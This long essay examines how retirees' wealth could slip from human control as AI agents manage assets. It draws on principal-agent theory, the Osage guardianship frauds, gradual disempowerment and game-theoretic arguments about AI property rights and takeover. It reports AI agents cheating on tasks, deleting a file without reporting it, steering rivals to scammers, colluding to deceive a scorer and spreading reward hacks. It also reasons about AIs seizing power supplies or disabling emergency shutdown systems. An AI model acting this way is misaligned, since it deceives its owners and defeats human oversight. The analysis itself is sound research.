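Ownership has several parts, and different people can hold them. Someone has legal title if a register or court recognises them as the owner, but with title alone their ownership is nominal. A right to income entitles its holder to dividends, rent or interest. A right to decide how the asset is used covers choices such as whether to sell, lend, vote or build. Effective control is the practical ability to do any of this, and it depends on who holds the passwords, understands the accounts and carries out the instructions.

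The couple's index fund already separates these parts. The couple have title to units in the fund, the fund owns the shares, and the fund's managers usually vote those shares. The couple keep the right to dividends and can sell their units on any trading day, if their broker carries out the order.

### Shareholders who do not run their companies

The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described this separation in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They found that managers who owned little of the stock controlled 44 percent of the 200 largest American companies outside finance, and that those they controlled held 58 percent of the group's wealth. The telephone company AT&T had more than half a million shareholders, none of whom owned as much as 1 percent. Berle and Means observed that a shareholder has no duties like those of a horse's owner, who has to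 feed the animal and eventually bury it. Shareholders had given up control in return for property they could sell at any time and did not have to look after.

Small shareholders have little reason to take control back. With $1 million spread across a $100 trillion market, the couple own a hundred-millionth of each company. If they spent $1 million on a campaign to replace a wasteful board, and the change added $100 million to the company's value, their shares would gain one dollar.

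American shareholders did well in the twentieth century, although most of them barely watched the managers of their companies. But those managers had to fear takeovers, lawsuits and prison, and human officials could understand what they had done. AI managers might not face the same limits.

### The cost of watching an agent

Economists call the owner the principal and the manager the agent. The principal-agent problem is that the agent knows more than the principal and may have different goals. Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divided the cost of this problem into what the principal spends on monitoring the agent, what the agent spends on proving its honesty, and the losses that remain despite both.

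Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance each year of making a bad or dishonest decision that costs the couple $100,000. Their expected loss is $2,000 a year. If an audit would prevent three quarters of that loss, it is worth up to $1,500, or ten hours of work at $150 an hour. In general, an audit pays for itself if

$$m < q\,p\,L$$

Here m is the cost of the audit, p is the yearly chance of a bad decision, L is the loss it causes, and q is the fraction of the expected loss that the audit prevents. If the audit took 40 hours, the couple would do better to skip it.

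If an agent made 10,000 trades a year, an auditor with ten hours to review them would have less than four seconds per trade. The auditor could check a random sample instead. If 1 percent of the trades were dishonest, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If the agent stole everything in a single trade, the sample would have only a 3 percent chance of including it. Random checks are therefore much better at catching repeated small thefts than one large theft.

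Severe punishment can make up for weak detection. A manager who steals $100,000 with a 3 percent chance of getting caught comes out ahead on average unless the punishment is as bad as losing at least about $3.2 million. Prison and a ruined career might be that bad for a person. It is unclear what would be as bad for an AI agent, though its developer could lose customers or face a lawsuit.

### One portfolio in five stages

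Suppose the couple want a stake in young companies that their index fund misses. They sell their shares in the fund and let an AI agent help them invest the $1 million directly.

At first the agent only gives advice. The couple can ask a rival adviser for a second opinion and ignore suggestions they dislike, so they can still catch a bad decision before it costs them money.

Then they let it trade. They can withdraw this permission, but they usually can't undo a completed trade. They can also compare their returns with an index, but poor management may take a long time to show up. If the agent falls short of the index by δ percentage points a year on average, and its yearly results typically vary by σ points around that average, the number of years needed for reasonable statistical confidence is about

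$$T = \left(\frac{2\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If the agent's returns fell short by 1 point a year and varied by 5 points, the couple would need a century of results to tell the shortfall from chance. By then, the agent would have cost them more than 60 percent of the wealth they could have had.

Next the agent votes their shares. Companies publish the results of votes, so the couple could learn that the agent had helped approve a sale of new shares at half price. They would need the support of many other shareholders to reverse the decision. If most households used the same AI model, its errors could decide the vote at every company at once.

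Once the agent also keeps the books, the couple may no longer be able to detect a bad decision, because they learn about its trades from records it controls. Bernard Madoff's clients were in a similar position. His firm managed their money, held it and produced their statements. When the fraud collapsed in 2008, those statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. An independent custodian, a separate firm that holds the assets and reports on them, would have made the fraud much harder to hide.

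Finally, the agent handles their legal affairs. If a friend then warned the couple that money was missing, they would have to ask the agent to gather evidence against itself and file the complaint. They could no longer reverse a bad decision without outside help. The couple would lose much less control if they let the agent trade and vote but kept their bookkeeping and legal work separate from it.

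### The guardians of Osage oil wealth

The Osage, a Native American nation in Oklahoma, were among the richest people in the world in the 1920s, but many lost money to court-appointed managers. When Congress divided the reservation in 1906, the tribe kept the minerals under it as common property. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received a headright, an equal share of the income from oil and gas. According to *Culture Clash* (Webb-Storey, 1998), a headright paid between $8,600 and $13,400 a year from 1921 to 1925.

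The guardians' power came from federal laws. The 1906 act let the Secretary of the Interior issue certificates of competency to adults who could manage their own affairs. A 1912 act gave the county court authority over the estates of Osages it judged incompetent, and the court appointed guardians to manage those estates. In 1921, Congress limited adults without a certificate to $1,000 a quarter and told the Secretary to invest the rest. At the highest headright income, that left $9,400 a year to invest. But the Interior Department at first took the law to mean that a guardian should receive a ward's whole income.

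The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading in November 1924, in a case about the income of an Osage woman named Rosa Lasley. It ruled that guardians could receive only $1,000 a quarter and that the Secretary had no direct control over money once a guardian had it. Only the county court could direct how the guardian invested it.

By then much of the money was gone. Webb-Storey cites a government estimate that about 600 guardians had made $8 million of surplus income disappear by December 1924, or roughly $13,000 each. Wards also paid an average of $1,200 a year for their guardian's services, and some guardians who owned shops sold them goods at three or four times the normal price. The Osage Nation's fact sheet *Reign of Terror* adds that some allowances were so low that wards had to borrow from their own guardians, and then gave up assets worth far more than the debt. Other guardians were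 honest. In *Hickey v. United States* (1933), a federal appeals court noted that a guardian who had collected a ward's full income until September 1924 later returned the part he should not have received.

Martha Axe Roberts, the Shawnee widow of an Osage man, had inherited an income of at least $15,000 a year. According to a 1924 report that Webb-Storey quotes, her guardian told her she had no money and gave her $1.50 or $2.50 at a time as a personal loan. He took her car and furniture and published a notice warning people not to give her credit. Her baby fell ill and died without proper food or medical care. When her lawyer tried to have the guardian removed, the judge refused to admit a government record of her enrolment.

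Roberts knew that her guardian was mistreating her, so better information would not have saved her. People who could have stopped guardians like hers often had reasons not to. Banks wanted the guardians' accounts, merchants wanted the wards' business, and judges wanted to be re-elected. The Interior Department filed 25 lawsuits against dishonest guardians in 1924, and every defendant settled out of court.

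Help eventually came from Congress, which did not depend on the county's voters. *An Act To amend the Act of Congress of March 3, 1921* (1925) gave guardians 30 days to file itemised accounts under oath and told them to return whatever they had received above $4,000 a year for each adult. They also needed approval from both the court and a federal official to spend a ward's money. Still, nobody reviewed the charges behind the $2.3 million in medical bills that just over a thousand Osages under federal restrictions paid from 1926 to 1930.

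The comparison with AI managers is imperfect because the guardians got their power from a racist law that presumed their wards were incompetent, while the couple chose their agent and could at first dismiss it. The cases would be more alike if courts decided that unaided humans were unfit to manage complicated assets.

### Relative disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues described how owners in general could lose control without theft or hostile laws. In what they called relative disempowerment, people keep substantial wealth and purchasing power, but AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions. Growth figures look excellent, which may hide the loss of control. Eventually, almost all economic activity might serve purposes unrelated to human needs.

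Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and labour has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. People therefore steer the economy through what they buy and where they agree to work, usually without trying to. If AIs do the work, people lose much of this influence even if dividends replace their wages.

According to the paper, competition is likely to remove human oversight too. A company whose managers review every important decision will be slower than a rival that lets AI systems decide, and may go out of business. This pressure is weaker for households. If careful oversight cost the couple 1 percentage point of return a year, they would fall behind other investors but could still grow richer. But they couldn't make the companies they own shares in accept the same cost unless most other shareholders agreed.

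Kulveit and colleagues also considered an extreme case in which markets become too fast and complex for people to take part in economic decisions. They compared humans in that world to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Unlike cattle, however, humans could legally own the farm, and owners could at least try to replace the farmer. The comparison therefore holds only if ownership has already stopped giving them any control.

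### When the adviser shapes the owner's wishes

The principal-agent problem assumes the owner knows what she wants. Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, questioned this assumption in February 2026. He compared people dealing with much more capable AIs to a five-year-old dealing with her parents. The child has preferences, but her parents can usually change them, sometimes through pressure or manipulation, but often just by pointing out consequences or introducing her to something new. She also knows much less about the world than they do, so an adult could easily exploit her.

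An agent with this kind of influence would not need to hide anything. If the couple's adviser gradually persuaded them that voting was a chore and selling their field was sensible, they would approve every step. An audit that checked whether the adviser had followed their instructions would find no fault.

Kulveit suggested that the law might have to protect human minds from some kinds of influence, much as it protects children. This is risky because whoever decides that an owner needs protecting may gain control of her property. Marketplace's *How government-mandated “guardianship” enabled the Osage murders* (2023) mentions a guardian who regarded an Osage adult as "a child six or eight years old", and guardians could refuse their wards purchases as small as a tube of toothpaste.

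The parent analogy may exaggerate the danger, because adults can consult several advisers with different interests, while a young child mostly hears from her parents. It also leaves out that most parents want their children to do well. An adviser that changed the couple's minds by telling them true and relevant things would be doing its job. But the couple might not be able to tell honest persuasion from manipulation.

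### How AI agents behaved in 2026

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using, and did not report doing so.

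If an agent cheated in 0.8 percent of the jobs it did for the couple, and it did one job every working day, it would have an 87 percent chance of cheating at least once a year. That calculation assumes the agent would cheat as often when managing their money as it did in the test, which it might not. None of the tracker's nine risk areas covers managing assets, and cheating to finish a task is different from stealing from a client. The scores measure how often an agent cheats, not how much damage it does. A run also ends when the task does, while an investment manager may look after the same money for decades. An agent's score may therefore be a poor guide to how it would behave once it controlled a fortune. The scores are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

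The tracker's tests of manipulation are more relevant to Kulveit's worry. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0 percent for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7 percent for dark patterns (manipulative design tricks). A sycophantic adviser might never tell an investor that her favourite idea is bad.

Another 2026 test did involve money, though only in a simulation. The company Andon Labs had AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. When rivals asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recommend good suppliers, it gave them contact details for scammers. This deceived its competitors rather than its owner, so an owner who looked only at profits might have been pleased.

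Reports from real use are harder to interpret. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* rates 121 of them as severe and labels 49 as misuse of passwords or other credentials. The complaints are unverified, and the collection leaves out jobs that went well, so it can't show how often agents misbehave.

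### Could AI agents serve owners better than people do?

Human managers do not set a high standard. Many financial advisers charge about 1 percent of a client's assets a year, which would take $10,000 of the couple's $50,000 income. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices, roughly nine in ten actively managed funds that invest in large US companies do worse than the index over 15 years. An AI agent could charge far less. Owners could also test it on thousands of simulated portfolios before trusting it with real money, which they can't do with a person.

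AI could make auditing much cheaper too. A human auditor with ten hours has to sample the couple's 10,000 trades, but an AI auditor could read every one. A single large theft would then be as likely to be reviewed as habitual skimming. If the audit cost $15 instead of $1,500, it would be worth doing even if a bad decision were 100 times less likely. Rival agents could compete for the couple's business by finding each other's mistakes.

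How well this works depends on whether the auditors fail independently. If three auditors each miss 10 percent of bad decisions, and their errors are unrelated, all three will miss only one in a thousand. But if there is also a 5 percent chance that a shared flaw or collusion makes them all fail together, they will miss about 5.1 percent, and hiring more auditors of the same kind will barely help.

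Experiments suggest that AI agents may not be very independent of one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents worked on tasks and could see what their teammates had submitted. Of those that saw a cheat that had passed, 94 percent cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34 percent of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

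Auditors might resist better than the agents Vaid studied, which did the work rather than only inspecting it. But Faisal described a worrying case from July 2026, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive an automatic scorer. Auditors can also miss things. When the British government's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating, it treated the results as lower bounds because the monitor might overlook some cases.

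The couple could reduce these risks by choosing a manager and an auditor from different developers, and by keeping the assets with a custodian that neither of them controls. A trust could make this arrangement legally binding. But these checks help only while courts and custodians enforce the couple's rights, and they would do little against agents strong enough to seize the assets openly.

Faithful agents might give shareholders back some of the control that Berle and Means thought they had lost. An agent could easily read every company's proposals and arrange to vote with the agents of ten million other households. Together they might replace a board that no small investor could challenge alone. Kulveit and colleagues argued that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend would not be enough, because competition would still push companies and governments to rely less on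 people. That seems right about governments, which do not answer only to shareholders. It is less convincing about companies, because owners who could easily vote together could require human oversight in every company they owned, and none of these companies would then lose business to another by keeping it. They could still lose business to companies with other owners. And if most of the ten million agents ran on the same model, its developer might have more power over those boards than the households did.

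## Why would stronger agents respect the property of weaker ones?

A court can protect the retired couple from a dishonest manager because the state behind the court is stronger than the manager. If AIs became stronger than any human state, the couple would be safe only if the AIs had their own reasons to leave their property alone. AIs might be kind, but several writers have proposed reasons that would also persuade an AI that cares nothing for people. Such an AI might profit from trading with humans, or might fear that robbing them would put its own property at risk.

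### Fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion, excluding federal property. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Each of the other Americans would gain about $2,900. Assadi thinks the main reason they hold back is that nobody would trust property rights afterwards. Oregonians would wonder whether they were next, and people everywhere would invest less. American households own more than $160 trillion in assets, so a drop of less than 1 percent in their value would cancel the gain.

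He thinks AIs with property would reason in the same way. Complex economies need secure property, because people who expect to lose what they make stop working and investing. Property is secure because it is a focal point, a rule that many agents settle on because each expects the others to. Taking everything from one group would make every other owner less sure that the rule still held. AIs that owned property would therefore have a reason to protect all owners, even humans who produced nothing. The argument doesn't depend on AIs liking humans, needing their work or fearing their armies.

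Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi for AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, suggested that AIs could avoid this fear by protecting only owners who do useful work. Assadi answered by imagining three types of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. Type A is useful now but will one day be obsolete and live off its savings, as humans do, so a rule that let others rob the useless would threaten it. Type C might never become obsolete, but it might still leave humans alone if robbing them would frighten types A and B into striking or demanding higher wages.

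Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs have a better focal point to switch to. A single AI that could do everything by itself would need no property system. He thinks this could happen if AI software improved itself explosively, which requires each doubling of total research effort to more than double the software's efficiency. He gave such an explosion a 5 to 10 percent chance, because AIs would have to rely on existing chips and generate all their own data. He published that estimate by January 2026, and it may be too low because AI has advanced so quickly since then.

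AIs that could coordinate perfectly wouldn't need property either. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans, but he doubts that they will escape the two problems that make bargaining fail between rational parties: each side has private information, and neither can bind its future self. He is most optimistic about a slow transition in which many kinds of AI, with different abilities, join organisations of humans and machines. The remaining possibility is that AIs agree to respect only each other's property.

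### Peace through trade

Salib and Goldstein start from a world in which AIs have no rights. Humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. An attack by humans includes deleting or retraining an AI, and an attack by AIs includes anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs assigned to these choices are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
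| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans stay peaceful, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. AIs therefore do better by attacking whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, though they would each have gotten 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful.

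In one version of the game, a law against deleting AIs keeps the peace when a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, because AIs that obey get 1,500 and the humans who exploit them get 3,500. The law fails if the attack is worth only 3,999, because no division of that amount gives AIs more than the 1,000 they get by fighting and humans more than the 3,000 they get by leaving AIs alone. AIs would also expect humans to repeal such a law once it became inconvenient, since it burdens humans and brings them no direct benefit.

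Contracts work better because both sides gain from them. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time. In the model, each trade gives both parties 3, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would have brought. For these contracts to be worth making, AIs also need to be able to own what they earn and sue anyone who damages it.

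Salib and Goldstein left out discounting, writing that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is small. At 5 percent a year, an endless series of daily trades is worth about 22,000 today, far more than an attack. An endless series of weekly trades is worth only about 3,200, so attacking is worth more no matter how long the trading could have gone on.

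Salib and Goldstein cite some evidence that trade promotes peace between humans. One study found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. The experiment is especially relevant to the couple, because a financial stake changed how participants voted even though they didn't work for the other side or sell it anything. AIs that held shares in the same companies as humans might likewise have more to lose from a conflict.

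### When humans have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein think that human labour could stay valuable long after AIs surpass people at every task. If AIs were short of advanced chips, they might hire people to maintain servers and save the chips for more valuable work. They could pay in food and energy, which they could easily spare. But if AIs were short of energy, feeding human workers would use up what they needed most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AIs would then have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

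Humans could also trade land and other resources, but only until they had sold them. The couple could instead lease out their wheat field every year, but the field would grow just as much wheat without them, so an AI that seized it would get the same harvest and pay no rent. For an indifferent AI, paying the couple is like the law against deletion in that it means giving something up for nothing in return. By Salib and Goldstein's reasoning, a promise to pay would not be credible unless AIs had some further reason to keep it.

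One such reason might be the cost of fighting. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40 percent from war, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each of them half. More generally, suppose AIs would win with probability p and a war would destroy a fraction d of everything. If AIs care only about how much they end up with, they do better by leaving humans a share h as long as

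$$h < 1 - p(1-d)$$

If AIs were 99 percent sure of winning and a war would destroy 20 percent of everything, they would do better to let humans keep up to about 21 percent than to fight. If they were 99.9 percent sure and the war would destroy 1 percent, the limit would be about 1.1 percent. So even a weak defence could protect a small share of wealth. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could raise the cost of war with a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. But such a system would be dangerous, because it could go off by accident, and AIs would have a strong reason to disable it first.

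### When would seizure pay?

A small repeated game shows how much Assadi's argument can do without trade or weapons. Suppose the strong agents can seize all human property at once and gain G. If they do, they lose trust in one another's property rights, which costs them V every year from then on. With a yearly discount rate r, that trust is worth V/r today. Seizure therefore pays if

$$G > \frac{V}{r}$$

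Suppose the strong earn 100 a year, would earn only 60 without trust, and discount the future at 5 percent. Trust then adds 40 a year (V), which is worth 800 today (40 / 0.05). If seizing human property would gain them 200 but end that trust, they leave it alone.

Impatience can reverse this result. If AIs expect a 22 percent chance each year that someone will shut them down, they discount the future at about 35 percent, and trust is worth only about 114 to them, so they would gain by taking the 200 now. (If they could use the property only slowly, a higher discount rate would also reduce its value, and impatience would matter less.) This supports Assadi's view that AIs should be able to keep savings after they become obsolete, because that would make them care more about the distant future.

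Now let the strong announce that they will respect only their own kind. If q is the chance that trust among them collapses anyway, seizure pays if

$$q < \frac{rG}{V}$$

With V still at 40, seizure pays if the chance of collapse is below these levels:

| What human property is worth to the strong | Discount rate of 5% | Discount rate of 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 25% | Seizure always pays |
| 20 | 2.5% | 17.5% |
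| 2 | 0.25% | 1.75% |

Patient AIs would spare human property worth 200 only if they saw at least a one-in-four chance that their promise to one another would fail, but a one-in-400 chance would be enough for them to spare property worth 2. So as humans' share of wealth shrank, they would lose influence but also become less worth robbing. The most dangerous period might come early, when AIs are already strong and humans still own nearly everything.

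The game treats the strong as one agent, but separate agents would have more incentive to steal. An AI that owned 1 percent of the strong agents' wealth would bear only 1 percent of the damage from a collapse of trust, or about 8, so it would profit from stealing 10 even if it knew that trust would collapse. Salib and Goldstein cite an example from Portugal, where the Inquisition confiscated the property of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, because they could not collect a debt from someone in an Inquisition prison. The attack on one group damaged trust more widely, as in Assadi's mechanism. But the Inquisition kept the property while the whole country bore the cost, and the confiscations continued for about two centuries.

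The owners would therefore need someone to punish small thieves. Assadi said on AXRP that AIs might police one another. Filan worried that one seizure could set off others, because each would reduce trust and so leave the next thief less of it to destroy. Even if each AI were very unlikely to start this, the risk would add up across many AIs, as it did across generations of ems in Caplan's calculation.

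Jan Kulveit has criticised economists for taking well-defined and enforced property rights for granted in most of their models. In practice, a property right is often a row in a database, and it holds only while someone can notice a violation and is able and willing to act against it. The game above has the same weakness, because it assumes that owners see the seizure and react. An AI that quietly altered a share register, or talked the couple into signing their shares away, might not frighten anyone.

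### A rule that protects only AIs

*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the main reply to Assadi's kind of argument. In terms of the game, they think q would be close to zero. One AI could watch another rob humans without fearing for its own property, just as people who see a farmer take eggs from his hens don't conclude that he will rob his neighbours.

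They also expect AIs to have ways of building trust that humans lack. AIs might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, or redesign themselves to be easier to read. Two AIs could jointly build a third that both trusted to represent them. Humans could not safely join such a deal, because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

Assadi had argued that this kind of verification would be harder than it sounds, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves and an AI could hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer. He also pointed out that less sophisticated parties might be unable to inspect such an enforcer properly. This would apply to weaker AIs as well as to humans, so the agents that could verify one another might be a much smaller group than "all AIs". The type A AIs would then have good reason to worry. They would also have to trust successors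 that they could not inspect because nobody had built them yet.

Their worry would protect humans only if the strongest AIs still needed the weaker ones. Filan imagined the best AIs doing 60 percent of all work and weaker ones doing the other 40 percent. He suggested the best AIs could kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy those computers first. He added that small AIs might always be the cheapest way to do simple jobs, in which case the winners would have to build new small AIs. Neither could say whether attackers or defenders of a data centre would have the advantage.

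Assadi thinks we don't trade with ants because we can't explain an offer to them, whereas AIs could talk to us. Farm animals are a harder case for him. Filan pointed out that people kill pigs without fearing that doing so sets an example for AIs. Assadi answered that pigs aren't part of any mutual agreement against killing. He also said that most people have never thought about how AIs might one day treat them, while AIs will always know that stronger successors are coming. That difference is real, but the example still shows that people can go on killing for a long time without worrying about precedent.

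Assadi also compares humans to a man who sells ice cream on a beach. Amazon is far better organised than he is and doesn't rob him, so a large gap in ability need not lead to theft under a shared legal system. But a state stronger than Amazon protects the ice cream seller, and the question here is what happens without such a protector.

Yudkowsky and Soares instead imagine a city whose laws say that mice own most of the property and make all the big decisions, by running across a board with the options written on it. They predict that humans would soon hold nearly all the real power, though they don't claim to know how the arrangement would end. Humans among stronger AIs would be in the mice's position, except that they would start with working courts, companies and armies, and the AIs would develop inside these institutions. That might delay their loss of power for a long time, but it would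 not give them a way to enforce their rights once AIs ran all of those institutions. The Osage lost much of their oil income even though the law still recognised them as its owners.

The dispute is about whether the line between AIs and humans would stay fixed. Assadi argues that mixed groups of humans and AIs are at least as natural as an alliance of all AIs. He thinks denying AIs any rights would make the line between AIs and humans more obvious, as slavery did with the line between slaves and free people. The exclusion objection seems strongest if a few AIs permanently remain the most powerful and can read each other's minds, and weaker if AIs keep overtaking one another and each generation has savings to protect.

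### Tasmania, the Cherokee and India

Assadi argues that conquerors with better technology have rarely taken everything. The Mongols reportedly considered turning northern China into pasture, until their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax its people instead. The Spanish gave members of the Aztec royal family noble status because this made Mexico easier to run. These examples are less comforting than they look, because the conquered people were useful as taxpayers or administrators, and a retired couple in an automated economy would not be.

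The colonisation of Tasmania in the early nineteenth century is Assadi's clearest case of total expropriation that benefited those who did it. He attributes it to an enormous gap in technology and the lack of any Tasmanian authority that settlers could negotiate with.

Historians have disputed the claim about negotiation. In *Fate of a Free People* (1995), Henry Reynolds argued that Aboriginal Tasmanians stopped fighting because they believed they had reached an agreement with the government's envoy, George Augustus Robinson. The colony's governor, George Arthur, later called it a fatal error that the first settlers had made no treaty. The Tasmanians killed more than 200 colonists, according to Nicholas Clements's *The Black War* (2014). In 1830 Arthur sent about 2,200 men across the settled districts to drive them out, but they captured only two people. The government eventually exiled about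 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died. Aboriginal Tasmanians' descendants still live in Tasmania, mostly through women who had children with seal hunters and other colonists. The Tasmanians made seizure difficult and dangerous and were able to negotiate, yet they still lost all their land.

The Cherokee are a better comparison for humans who share a legal system with AIs. They had treaties with the United States, and by 1828 they had a written constitution and a newspaper. Some owned plantations and slaves. Georgia nevertheless claimed authority over their territory, barred them from testifying against white people in court, and gave away their land by lottery. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force there, but Georgia kept enforcing them. In 1838 federal troops began forcing about 16,000 Cherokees west, and by the usual estimate about 4,000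 died.

Assadi thinks this was irrational as well as cruel. He contrasts President Andrew Jackson's policy with Thomas Jefferson's. Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming, which needs less land, and give up the rest of their land. Assadi believes Jackson's broken promises made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened later wars, though he told AXRP that he was not an expert on this history.

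The contrast was less sharp than he suggests. In 1802 Jefferson's administration promised Georgia that it would end Native land claims in the state once it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms. A year later, Jefferson wrote privately that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans fall into debt, because they would then sell land to pay it off. Anthony Wallace's *Jefferson and the Indians* (1999) treats his policy as a forerunner of removal.

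Removal led to a war with the Seminoles, who refused to leave Florida, and about 1,500 American soldiers died in it. But Claudio Saunt, in *Unworthy Republic* (2020), estimated that the federal government earned slightly more from selling the land of the expelled nations than it spent on expelling them. Planters and speculators gained much more. Saunt also found that New York investors helped to finance the purchase of Native land in the South. These investors evidently did not fear losing their own property next, because they trusted that white owners would still be treated differently from Native owners. This is what Yudkowsky and Soares would predict, and it is the strongest historical evidence against Assadi's argument.

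British India supports him better. Assadi notes that some royal families kept their lands throughout British rule, and that the rulers of Hyderabad kept theirs until independent India took them in 1948. But the East India Company annexed several allied kingdoms in the 1840s and 1850s, sometimes because a ruler had died without a natural heir. Other princes and landlords had reason to think they might be next. In 1857 much of the Company's Bengal army rebelled, and many dispossessed rulers and landlords joined in. The British won, but in 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights and take no more territory. In *The Aftermath of Revolt* (1964), Thomas Metcalf describes how the government then courted princes and landlords as allies. Princely states still covered about two-fifths of India when British rule ended.

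The fear of being next changed British policy because those who felt it could fight and the British needed their help to govern. In the American case, the other Native nations had good reason to be afraid but lacked the power to stop removal, and the white investors who could have withheld their money were not afraid. Humans would therefore be safer if the strongest AIs needed the AIs that feared for their own property.

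### Should AIs own property?

Assadi's proposal is meant to create such AIs. He would let AIs refuse tasks, earn wages, sign contracts and own land, shares and bonds. Humans could own the same things, but not the AIs. He would limit these rights to AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations, which in his view ruled out the AIs available in early 2026. In the game, owning property would raise V, because the AIs would have more to lose if trust collapsed.

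Filan asked Assadi why anyone would pay to build an AI that could keep its wages, having asked Salib in an earlier interview whether a similar proposal was secretly a way to pause AI development. Assadi answered that developers would train AIs to want to pay them back, giving companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. Alternatively, the law could give the developer a share of the AI's earnings. Filan replied that a company able to train an AI to hand over its wages could probably train it to respect humans directly. Assadi agreed that property rights would then matter much less, but he expects the values of AIs to drift over many generations, so property might still protect humans after alignment had faded.

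Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs rights early, while AIs are still weak. Each side will attack if it expects the other to, even after contracts have made peace the best outcome for everyone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Humans would show that they intended to cooperate by giving up some control over AIs they could exploit. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs copy or improve themselves freely or have full privacy. They would also require AIs to report how they used their computing power and forbid them from investing in weapons.

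The main danger is that AIs could use their wealth to become so strong that they no longer had a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein accept this risk because they think AIs of moderate power would attack anyway if they had no rights. That conclusion depends heavily on their payoff table. If unarmed AIs without property would have stayed peaceful, giving them property could make humans less safe.

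Assadi expects AIs to earn more than humans, invest it, and so end up with most property whatever the law is. He put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These figures are guesses and leave out smaller losses. He also expects continued wars and revolutions among countries with different mixtures of humans and AIs, in which some owners will lose their property.

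## Could the holdings be taken by vote or by tax?

The retired couple could lose their property legally, unlike the Cherokee, whose land Georgia gave away in defiance of the Supreme Court. A majority could vote to raise taxes until the couple had nothing left, or to change the rules about what people may own. Owners already face this risk, and most keep their property. Copyable digital minds could make the risk much greater, because anyone who could afford the hardware could create voters.

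### One mind, one vote

Suppose every mind has one vote, and a population of one million digital minds doubles each month. They would outnumber the human voters in a country with 240 million of them after eight months, and all 8 billion humans after about 13. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, noted that democratic principles would then entitle digital minds to control welfare payments and the property system itself.

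An owner of hardware could also create a majority on purpose by running more minds that can vote. Suppose running a mind costs $2 an hour, or $48 a day. If 12 million people vote on a tax and it fails by 55 percent to 45, its supporters need about 1.2 million more votes. Running that many minds for a day would cost about $58 million. Persuading humans can cost more. A committee that opposed California's November 2026 ballot measure to tax billionaires raised more than $333 million, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026).

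A minimum voting age of 18 would raise the price of a vote to about $315,000, unless the copies worked and paid for their own hardware. If the law counted subjective years, an em running at a thousand times human speed would reach voting age in a week, though it would need about a thousand times as much hardware.

Being outvoted might not matter if the majority left people alone, but the couple can't stop paying taxes on a field. A commenter in *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion of democracy among ems, remarked that having no power over Google was no inconvenience. Google differs from a tax authority, though, because people can stop using it.

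### An income for every mind

Free copying would also ruin a guaranteed income. If a government divided $80 trillion a year equally among all minds, and the only minds were 8 billion humans, each would get $10,000. If there were also a million digital minds and their number doubled every month, the annual payment would fall to about $4,900 after 13 months and $76 after 20.

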